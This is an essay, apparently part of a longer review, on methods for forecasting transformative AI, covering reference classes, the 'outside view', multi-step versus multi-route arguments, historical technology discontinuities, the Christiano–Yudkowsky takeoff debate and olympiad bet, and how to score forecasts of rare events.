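The best evidence for Hanson's approach would be a growth pattern that was fitted only to earlier data and correctly forecast a later transition. His figures allow one crude test. Someone in 1700 who knew only about the change from hunting to farming would have expected the next era to grow 250 times faster than farming. Since the farming economy doubled every 900 years, the new doubling time would have been 3.6 years. The actual figure was about 15 years, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of four, while a forecast of continued farming-era growth would have been wrong by a factor of 60. The hunting economy had doubled nine times, so the same person would have expected the farming economy to do the same before the next era began. Industry arrived after seven doublings, about 1,800 years earlier than forecast. This single test, on figures that historians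 assembled long afterwards, gives Hanson's approach some support for predicting the size of a speed-up but none for predicting its date.

Yudkowsky needs cases in which people used causal reasoning to correctly predict, in writing, a break with all earlier trends. One candidate is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. He filed a patent on the idea the next year, well before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. Extrapolating from the power of chemical explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb. But one success proves little without a count of the causal forecasts that failed, including Yudkowsky's own about nanotechnology. Szilard could also draw on decades of precise measurements of the atomic nucleus, while forecasters of machine intelligence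 have no comparable theory of minds.

Even a good track record for one method would not settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson counts an AI's ability to redesign itself as one more factor among the dozens that have affected growth, most of which never changed the overall rate, while Yudkowsky counts it as a change in the process that generates all the other factors. Hanson accepts that the dispute comes down to a judgement about what counts as a "basic" change, and he would use concepts from growth economics to make that judgement. Yudkowsky objects that economists developed those concepts in a world where researchers had never been able to redesign themselves.

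## Which past cases and which rule a new technology falls under

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether self-improving AI belongs with farming and industry or with the first living things. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the reference class problem, and John Venn wrote about it in 1866. Any case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. The data alone don't show which frequency to use.

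*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we go by spectators in general, 33 percent by Canadians and 10 percent by scouts. Traditional advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the narrowest class here, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred.

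The counts settle the question. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of the ten must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. The percentages don't show this. Someone with the full records should check how the classes overlap before choosing between them, but forecasters of new technologies seldom have such complete records.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. People often treat it as a problem only for frequentists. He argues that the versions of the other interpretations that avoid it are too empty to guide anyone.

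The classical interpretation defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so the forecaster has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If the two cases are that AI transforms the economy this century and that it doesn't, the probability of transformation is one half. If there are eleven cases, one for a transformation in each decade and one for no transformation this century, it is ten elevenths. The logical interpretation defines a probability as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so the forecaster has to decide which evidence and which similarities count. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so the forecaster has to choose the set-up, which for AI could be one laboratory, the whole industry or the world economy.

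Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, escape the reference class problem if they ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent. But then 1 percent and 99 percent are equally acceptable forecasts of transformative AI by 2050. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories. Subjectivists who also ask that beliefs follow observed frequencies have to say which class those frequencies should come from. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, raises the same difficulty in medicine. He objects to a proposal to treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief because someone still has to decide which objective considerations should determine them.

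Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional, such as the chance that AI speeds up growth given that it is a technology like electricity. This removes the puzzle of which number is the true one, but he concedes that people still won't know which conditional probability to act on.

The problem is much less serious for someone who makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 1,000 patients, with one giving each patient a 30 percent chance of readmission and the other giving 10 percent. Those patients form their own reference class. If 290 of them are readmitted, the second model was wrong about them, and its developers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert argue that two models therefore can't remain equally well supported while differing substantially about a large share of cases. This doesn't help with a single case, because if transformative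 AI arrives in 2040, we can't tell from that one event whether 30 percent or 10 percent was the better forecast.

### Four classes for AI

Forecasters have put AI into at least four classes, and they suggest very different futures.

| Class | Timing it suggests | Effect it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New software products | Months or years from release to wide use, if people want them | Useful to customers, hardly visible in economic growth |
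| General-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity | Decades from invention to a clear rise in productivity | Perhaps a percentage point more growth a year |
| Transitions in economic growth | Sudden once under way, but at an uncertain date | Growth dozens of times faster |
| Past predictions of human-level AI | Later than predicted | None yet |

General-purpose technologies are slow to raise productivity because users have to reorganise around them. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around electric motors. The third class, Hanson's, contains only two measurable speed-ups.

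The record of the fourth class looks poor. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, includes "Platt's law", named after Charles Platt, which says that people always expect human-level AI in about 30 years. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but nobody had created it by the end of 2023. Some people use a broader class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put its success rate at zero.

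However, these records could hardly have included a success. People ask when human-level AI will arrive only while it hasn't, so every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. The same was true in 1902 of predictions of powered flight. The failures do show that many forecasters were too optimistic about dates, which is a reason to distrust the next confident date. But the lack of successes is weaker evidence here than it would be for a kind of prediction that people keep making after one comes true.

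Past predictions are mostly evidence about when AI will arrive, while the other three classes are mostly evidence about what happens afterward. AI could also move from one class to another. A chatbot is a software product, but it could be an early version of a general-purpose technology, as the first electric lights were.

### What people call the outside view

Forecasters can avoid explaining their choice of class by saying that "the outside view" supports them. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the things he had heard people describe that way. They included:

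- finding the frequency of an outcome in a reference class
- extrapolating a trend
- blending several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting claims that sound like science fiction
- appealing to a "prior", which might be pure intuition

He had a second list for "inside view". One well-known model of AI timelines, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was on both.

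Kokotajlo liked most of these techniques and thought each had its uses. He objected to calling them all "the outside view", because the studies that made the outside view respectable were about reference classes. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses of the term still involved one. For example, someone who thinks that their friends are biased towards early dates for AI may push their own estimate later and call this the outside view. But they have chosen the size of the correction by intuition, whereas the original studies took it from the reference class. They have also probably not looked for biases in the other direction.

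Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the specific technique instead. He also suggested the word "analogy" for comparisons with a few loosely similar cases. Yudkowsky agreed that the terms were being abused but doubted that changing them would help. He expected people to keep choosing whatever class gave the answer they wanted and call it "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo replied that the longer name would at least prompt listeners to ask which class was used and why.

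Other readers defended the old terms. In a later review of the post, one reader said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their forecasts. They added that "truth" and "entropy" are still good concepts even though people misuse them too. This reader would ask people to be more specific without banning the words. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer saw a real difference between the two lists, with the first containing techniques for finding patterns and the second containing techniques for finding mechanisms. The reviewer found this distinction useful for keeping track of what an argument is meant to do, without assuming that science favours either side.

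Kokotajlo seems right about the evidence, though the reviewers may still be right about the terminology. Some of the other techniques have their own evidence. Trend extrapolation, for example, is supported by Farmer and Lafond's cost records and by Tetlock's research on experts. But those results are not evidence for distrusting whatever sounds weird.

One commenter gave an example of a loose reference class being useful. Some people had argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of insects around the time computers reached the processing power of insect brains, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. The commenter replied that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made much the same comparison around 1990, and that in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had credited the computers of the 1970s with roughly insect-level intelligence. Clever people seem to compare weak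 AI systems to insects in every decade, which is a reason to distrust the comparison. Another commenter said Bostrom had probably meant only "pretty dumb". The first accepted that the objection would lose its force if someone carefully measured AI systems against real insects. The reference class was therefore a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it could not replace that evidence.

### Many steps and many routes

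Even people who agree on the class of past cases may apply different rules of thumb to it. One rule is that plans with many steps usually fail, as with Kahneman and Tversky's late building. If a technology needs ten steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent.

The opposite rule is that people usually reach a goal if there are many routes to it. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that pessimists pick one version of a technology, find a step that looks hard and declare the technology impossible. A critic of the Wright brothers could have been right that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's, but wrong to conclude that people would never fly. Balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all work, though none flies much like a bird. The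 Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because only one had to work.

Suppose there are five independent routes to the goal, each with ten steps that each have a 70 percent chance of success. A single route then has about a 2.8 percent chance of working. The chance that all five fail is (1 − 0.028)⁵, or about 87 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 13 percent, nearly five times the chance for a single route. It would take 25 such routes to make success more likely than not.

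Gwern's argument is stronger if each step has alternatives. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each way of doing a step has an independent 70 percent chance of working. With one way to do each step, the chance of completing all ten is 3 percent. With two ways, a step fails only 9 percent of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 0.91¹⁰, or 39 percent. With three ways, it is 76 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how replaceable the parts are assumed to be.

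Having several routes to a technology helps much less if they all depend on the same thing. If every route requires a material that has only a 10 percent chance of ever being affordable, the chance that any of them succeeds can't exceed 10 percent. Gwern accepts this and allows two kinds of pessimistic argument, a proof that something like thermodynamics rules out the goal itself or a bottleneck that every version has to pass through. He compares two ways of producing a human genome chosen for particular traits. Breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, for which there is probably only one workable procedure. Writing a genome from scratch depends on joining nucleotides, which chemists can do in many ways. He therefore bets on writing genomes, even though embryo breeding had a considerable head start.

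This is a sensible way to look for weak points, but Gwern's evidence for the rule has the same defect as Ridley's evidence for Amara's law, because the bomb, the Moon landing and the light bulb are all successes. Commercial fusion power has had many routes since the 1950s, including several shapes of magnetic bottle and several ways of crushing fuel pellets, but no power station runs on it yet. One of those routes may eventually work, but the many-routes rule doesn't include a date. Gwern suggests extending a trend by 20 years and treats being wrong by that much as "a minor error of timing", but an error that large matters to someone who has to forecast what will exist in 2043.

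The two rules conflict less when people state the question fully. "Will this design work?" is about many steps, while "Will anyone ever do this by any means?" is mostly about many routes. Forecasts of whether a technology will arrive by a given year fall somewhere in between, because a route counts only if it is finished by then.

### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most explicit use of the many-steps rule for AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require wide deployment, and they estimated the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded.

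| Step by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
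| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4 percent. The product of the first five is already 1.1 percent, so the wars and pandemics make much less difference than the technology. Treating the first three steps as certain and keeping the other seven figures gives only about 10 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they consider two ways it might be unfair. The first is that they might have overlooked parallel routes, and they cite Gwern's essay on the danger of being too confident in one scenario. They answer that their steps are generic. The first step, for example, covers any algorithm, so its 60 percent probability already includes every approach researchers might try. They do assume that AI will run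 on transistors made in expensive factories, and they defend that assumption at length.

This is a good answer for the algorithms but a weaker one for the robots. Robots are necessary only because the definition covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work. An AI that did all office work and scientific research but had no cheap robots would not meet it, and neither would a superhuman AI that cost $1,000 an hour. They say that the bar is high, but readers who remember only "less than 1 percent" may mistake it for the chance that AI transforms society. AI could do that in more ways than it could meet the contest's definition.

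The second possible error is to estimate each step as though the others had not happened. Suppose each of ten steps looks 70 percent likely today, but once the first has succeeded, each of the others is 90 percent likely, because success shows that the field is in good shape. The chance of all ten is then 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or 27 percent, instead of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust for this. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation. But they did not expect AI to speed up hardware progress much. This assumption affects several steps, so someone who thinks that AI systems doing research would quickly cut running costs and design better robots will want to raise the probabilities of all those steps together.

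Whoever makes the list also partly decides how many steps it has. A sceptic could split the robot forecast into hands, batteries and factories, give each a moderate chance, and get a lower overall probability without learning anything about robots. An optimist could raise the probability just as easily by listing several alternative routes to success.

The forecast dates from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, so anyone who uses the framework now should estimate the software steps again. Nobody can score the final figure until 2043, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence of whether the right number was 0.4 percent or 10 percent.

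### Szabo's tests for futurists

In 2009 the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed several rules of thumb for finding flaws in futurists' claims. Some of them conflict directly with Gwern's.

His first test is to look for an easier thing that would provide much of the same value and ask why nobody has done it. For example, if people want to settle the ocean on artificial islands, why don't communities already live permanently on cruise ships? (A reader told him that one does, on a ship called *The World*.) For AI that does every job, the easier thing is AI that does parts of some jobs. In 2009 a sceptic could fairly ask where it was. Many people now pay for systems that write text and computer code, so the test counts against transformative AI much less than it did then. But passing the test doesn't show that the harder thing will follow.

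His second test is whether someone has proposed a cheap, early experiment that could show the claim to be false. Szabo put AI among the ideas he called "conveniently unfalsifiable". He also argued that any given untestable theory has about zero chance of being true, because people could dream up a nearly infinite number of them. That doesn't follow, because people don't choose which theories to take seriously at random. But the request for early tests is reasonable. Forecasters can now meet part of it by predicting what AI systems will be able to do next year, though they can do much less to test claims about how a far more capable system would behave.

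As part of the same test, Szabo wanted futurists to explain why people who had made similar predictions 30 years earlier were wrong. This is a useful question for anyone who argues that AI doesn't belong in the class of failed predictions. One possible answer is that earlier researchers had far too little computing power. A sceptic can check this causal claim by looking at whether AI improved as computing power grew.

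Szabo also warned that exponential curves are usually the first half of an S-shaped curve that flattens. Transport speeds, for example, rose steeply until aircraft reached the sound barrier. Gwern accepts that each technology's curve flattens but replies that a long exponential is often made up of several such curves in succession, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes. They therefore disagree about whether the sceptic must show that no successor will arrive or the futurist must show that one will. Computing has so far fit Gwern's view, while transport fits Szabo's, because speeds levelled off even though propellers, jets and rockets were all available.

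Another test is whether people have an interest in the claims they make. Szabo's example was astrobiologists, who would have trouble getting funding if they thought alien life was too rare to find. AI companies attract investors by promising a great deal, safety organisations attract donors by warning of disaster, and sceptics have audiences to please. The test is a reason to check everyone's arguments, but it doesn't show which way to move the forecast.

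### When no class fits

Szabo distrusted numerical guesses about remote futures and joked that the best answer was usually "50%, plus or minus 50%". In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of this argument about the risk that AI causes human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but they argued that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, and that there is no theory from which to calculate its probability. The estimates are therefore forecasters' personal judgements expressed as numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor concluded are too unreliable to guide policy.

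Hájek argues that no event has a uniquely correct reference class. If so, the lack of one can't by itself rule out a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how badly the available classes fit and on the lack of a record to check the forecasters against. Both points are much stronger for human extinction than for something like the price of solar panels. They are also stronger for extinction than for the arrival date of a particular AI ability, since forecasters can at least practise on other abilities.

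The usual reply is that decisions still require probabilities. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a safety programme would cost $10 billion and reduce the risk by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1 percent. An official who refuses to give a probability still has to decide whether to fund the programme, and so has to act as if the risk were above or below 0.1 percent.

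But the official doesn't need a precise figure. If reasonable estimates run from 0.01 to 10 percent, a programme with the same effect that costs $100 million is worth having at any estimate in that range, because its threshold is 0.001 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies like this, that make sense under widely different estimates of the risk. The $10 billion programme is harder to decide on because its threshold falls inside the range, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can support. The reply shows that the official has to make a judgement there, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable.

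### Averaging several classes

A forecaster can combine several reference classes instead of choosing one. Davidson combined his four classes by judgement. CeSIA describes a simpler practice used by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who finds three to five similar historical cases, possibly from different reference classes, and uses their average as a starting point. A forecaster then needs strong evidence to move far from that average.

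Averaging several past cases cancels some of their errors if those errors run in different directions, so the average has a lower variance than a single case. The study of television audiences similarly found that averaging five earlier programmes worked better than relying on one. Averaging also makes it harder for someone to win an argument by finding one convenient precedent.

The forecaster still has to choose the cases and describe them correctly. CeSIA illustrates the method by estimating how long AI will take to go from safe to dangerous abilities. It bases its estimate of two to five years on language models, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the passage of nuclear technology "from peaceful to military applications". But more than five years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb in 1945, and civilian power stations came after the bomb.

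Averaging forecasts can also produce a range that none of them supports. In another of CeSIA's examples, past breakthroughs suggest a gap of three to four years before the next one, while the trend in computing power suggests one and a half to two. CeSIA's combined forecast is two to three years, with wider intervals. If the forecaster thinks one of the two methods is right but doesn't know which, the forecast should have a peak in each method's range and lower probability between them.

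The four classes for AI show the problem on a larger scale. Suppose they suggest these chances that the world economy will double within a single year before 2060: 0.1 percent from software products, 1 percent from general-purpose technologies, 60 percent from growth transitions and 2 percent from past predictions. The ordinary average is about 16 percent. Nearly all of it comes from growth transitions, so the forecaster has in effect divided the answer from Hanson's class by four. Without any new information about AI, the forecaster could raise the average to 25 percent by counting farming and industry as separate classes, each suggesting 60 percent. They could also keep the four classes and get about 2 percent by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes the fourth root.

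Weighting the classes can help if the forecaster has reasons for the weights, but those reasons have to come from something other than the averages, such as knowledge of what made growth speed up before. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between classes. If AI's ability to do research matters most, and nothing in any of the classes could do research on its own, the forecasts from all of them may be wrong in the same direction, and adding more classes won't correct the error.

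## How often trends break and what a rare failure costs

Most rules of thumb about new technologies assume that a past pattern will continue, so how often they fail depends on how often such patterns break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for abrupt breaks, or discontinuities. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

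### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best machine of five years ago produced 600 units, output had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine produces 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the new machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point was well outside it.

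The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Most departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse to extrapolate reliably. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
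| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
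| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

These figures depend heavily on how fast progress was beforehand. If output in the example had been rising by 20 units a year instead of 2, the same new machine would have been five years early and would not have counted. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful per kilogram, so almost any large improvement would have been centuries early.

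They also depend on which curve is fitted to the past. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) calculates that on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted the past better, but it would have forecast the 1870s very badly, because by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

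### From a list of jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps, so its list can't show how common jumps are. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It chose among these partly by how likely a jump seemed and partly by whether it could find data. Of the 38 trends it investigated, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share only as a loose upper bound for technological trends in general.

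Grace also found that large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, which implies a chance of about 2 percent over 20 years. But they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend, because each jump was so large. The yearly rate is useful for judging whether a trend will hold until 2030, while the 14 percent is more relevant to whether a distant level of performance will arrive gradually or all at once. Both figures are probably too high because they come from the same selected cases.

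In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 12, or 24 percent, had undergone a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this up to 10 percent. Excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. From this he estimated a chance of roughly 1 percent a year for technologies that have such a jump at all, or 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general.

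This equals AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement isn't very reassuring, because one figure includes a guess of one third and the other comes from trends chosen for their jumps. Sempere also made the judgements quickly. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study found eight technologies that both Sempere and AI Impacts had examined. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly having a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

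For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30 percent and the yearly rate, if there is one, to 2 percent. Over 20 years this gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 10 percent. He says he did not reach these numbers in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest model four months earlier. But other readers replied that its errors in predicting text had fallen only about as far as the trend from smaller models implied.

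### Where the jumps occurred

In AI Impacts' study, the number of jumps in a trend varied with what was measured. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends closest to a product's main purpose had a large jump. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. Progress may be smoother on measures that many people are trying to improve, though Grace lists this as a question to investigate.

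Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image-labelling errors, jumped ahead by ten or more years of progress. The chess record is fairly good evidence because it covers 34 years. The image record isn't, because the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest.

Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes got faster gradually after 1903, but they needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic nonstop. By the time one had that range, planes were far faster than ships, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped with the first nonstop flight. Grace estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the ships in 1903. A forecaster could have predicted the jump by tracking the speed and range of planes, but not by extending the record for Atlantic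 crossings.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just watched a trend break shouldn't expect the old rate to return. The pyramids are an exception, since nobody built anything taller than the last record-breaking pyramid for nearly 4,000 years.

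### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected it to be much smoother than Yudkowsky did. The first transcript starts from Christiano's essay about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano thought that when many people work on something valuable, they find the easy improvements early, which leaves few big jumps for later. He therefore expected AI to be mediocre at research before it was excellent. He also argued that AI would take over the work of improving AI at about the point when it could do it as fast as people, because by the time it was much faster it would already have taken over.

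Yudkowsky still expected the sudden leap he had argued for in 2008, and he compared it to the evolution of humans from earlier apes. He also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016. He had described it at the time as at least a decade ahead of the trend. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and that people had invested very little in computer Go before AlphaGo.

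That reply is consistent with Christiano's rule, but it makes the rule hard to test because someone has to decide how crowded a field was. One critic pointed to startups, which often succeed where large companies had strong reasons to try but failed. Before such a startup arrived, its field was crowded if the field is "software" but nearly empty if the field is the startup's particular idea.

Another reader thought the two men were partly talking past each other, because a perfectly smooth process can still change character. In the reader's model, people improve AI at a constant rate h, and AI adds to this in proportion to its own quality A:

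rate of improvement = h + rA.

If h = 1, r = 0.1 and A starts at zero, A reaches about 6.5 after five years, and its growth looks like a slightly bent line. Extending the average pace of those five years gives a forecast of about 39 after 30 years, but the model gives 191. The trend forecast is too low by a factor of about five, even though the curve has no jumps.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term event they disagreed about, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent.

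In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached that level. In Willison's blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei explains that the model worked under the human contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, but this is weak evidence that he is the more reliable forecaster. He had given the event about twice Christiano's probability, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by at most two to one. Christiano agreed that even this was probably too much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He had also written in advance that they would learn little from the bet about extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate,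 and little about crowded fields, because investment in proving theorems by computer had been low. But he said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

The order of events supports Christiano somewhat more than the outcome of the bet does. By April 2024 a specialised program could solve 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported silver-medal results, a year before AI reached gold. Christiano would have expected AI to reach the lower standard first, but gold came sooner than he thought likely. Neither man's view of takeoff depends much on contest mathematics. Yudkowsky also expected fairly gradual progress before the final acceleration, so years of smooth results would not refute him.

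### The expert and the rock

If the chance of a large break is 0.1 percent a year, someone who always forecasts that a trend won't break will be right in 999 years out of 1,000. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, described experts like this in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) quotes and disputes at length in *Rock is Strong*. One is a security guard who stops checking noises at night because they are nearly always the wind. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do just as well. Another is a futurist who answers every announcement of a revolutionary invention by saying it won't change anything.

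In another of his stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen's honest volcanologists sometimes give false alarms, and she punishes them for it. Their rivals always tell her that the volcano is safe, so she promotes them. After 500 years only the rivals are left, and the volcano erupts. The chance of 500 years without an eruption is about 61 percent (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Over a 40-year career, a rival would have a 96 percent chance of never being wrong.

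Alexander's second worry was false confidence. Suppose an honest volcanologist catches nine eruptions in ten and never gives a false alarm. Two independent all-clears would divide the odds of an eruption by 100, and the queen could raise her confidence in safety from 99.9 to 99.999 percent. But if both experts are secretly following the rule, they would have given the all-clear whatever the volcano was doing, so their agreement is no evidence and she should stay at 99.9 percent.

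Mowshowitz thinks the essay makes these rules seem more accurate and easier to apply than they are. If a sceptic has been wrong once and is still right 99.9 percent of the time, she must have judged about a thousand claims. It is also unclear what "nothing ever changes" implies for a particular question, such as whether some country will become a dictatorship in the next ten years. And if the futurist gives every change almost no chance, the first one that happens will ruin his score. Mowshowitz still sees a use for the rule. He imagines the best forecaster keeping the futurist's rock on the desk as a reminder not to get overexcited.

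Alexander blames incentives for much of the rest. The queen got reassurance because she rewarded it, and a shop may employ a guard mainly to satisfy its insurer. He also thinks people who know how accurate the rule is should already discount experts who agree with it. That is good advice, but people can follow it only if they know which experts are relying on the rule, and the experts in his examples hid this.

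### Scoring "never" against "2 percent"

Scoring forecasters on past predictions helps less than one might hope when the event is rare. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, with a 2 percent chance of occurring. Suppose that is the chance each year, and that one forecaster says "2 percent" every year while another says "never". After 20 years there is a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) that nothing has happened, in which case "never" has the better record and an employer who promotes the forecaster with the better score will pick the wrong one.

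The eventual miss affects two common scores very differently. For a yes-or-no event, the simple form of the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This gives half the value of the Good Judgment Project's version. The logarithmic score used here is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores. The totals are as follows.

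| | "Never" | "2 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, 20 years without the event | 0 | 0.008 |
| Brier, 50 years with one event | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic, 20 years without the event | 0 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic, 50 years with one event | infinite | 4.90 |

Sempere writes that when the event finally comes, the people who said 2 percent will have the poorer record. That is true only before the event is scored. With the event included, the 2 percent forecaster's Brier total over 50 years is 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98, against 1.00 for "never". Lower scores are better, so the 2 percent forecaster wins, but the difference is small enough that Sempere's point mostly holds.

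If the true chance of an event is p and someone forecasts f, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². Only the second term depends on the forecast. Forecasting 0 percent when the true chance is 2 percent adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the expected score. Forecasting 52 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds the same amount, although for most decisions the first mistake is far worse.

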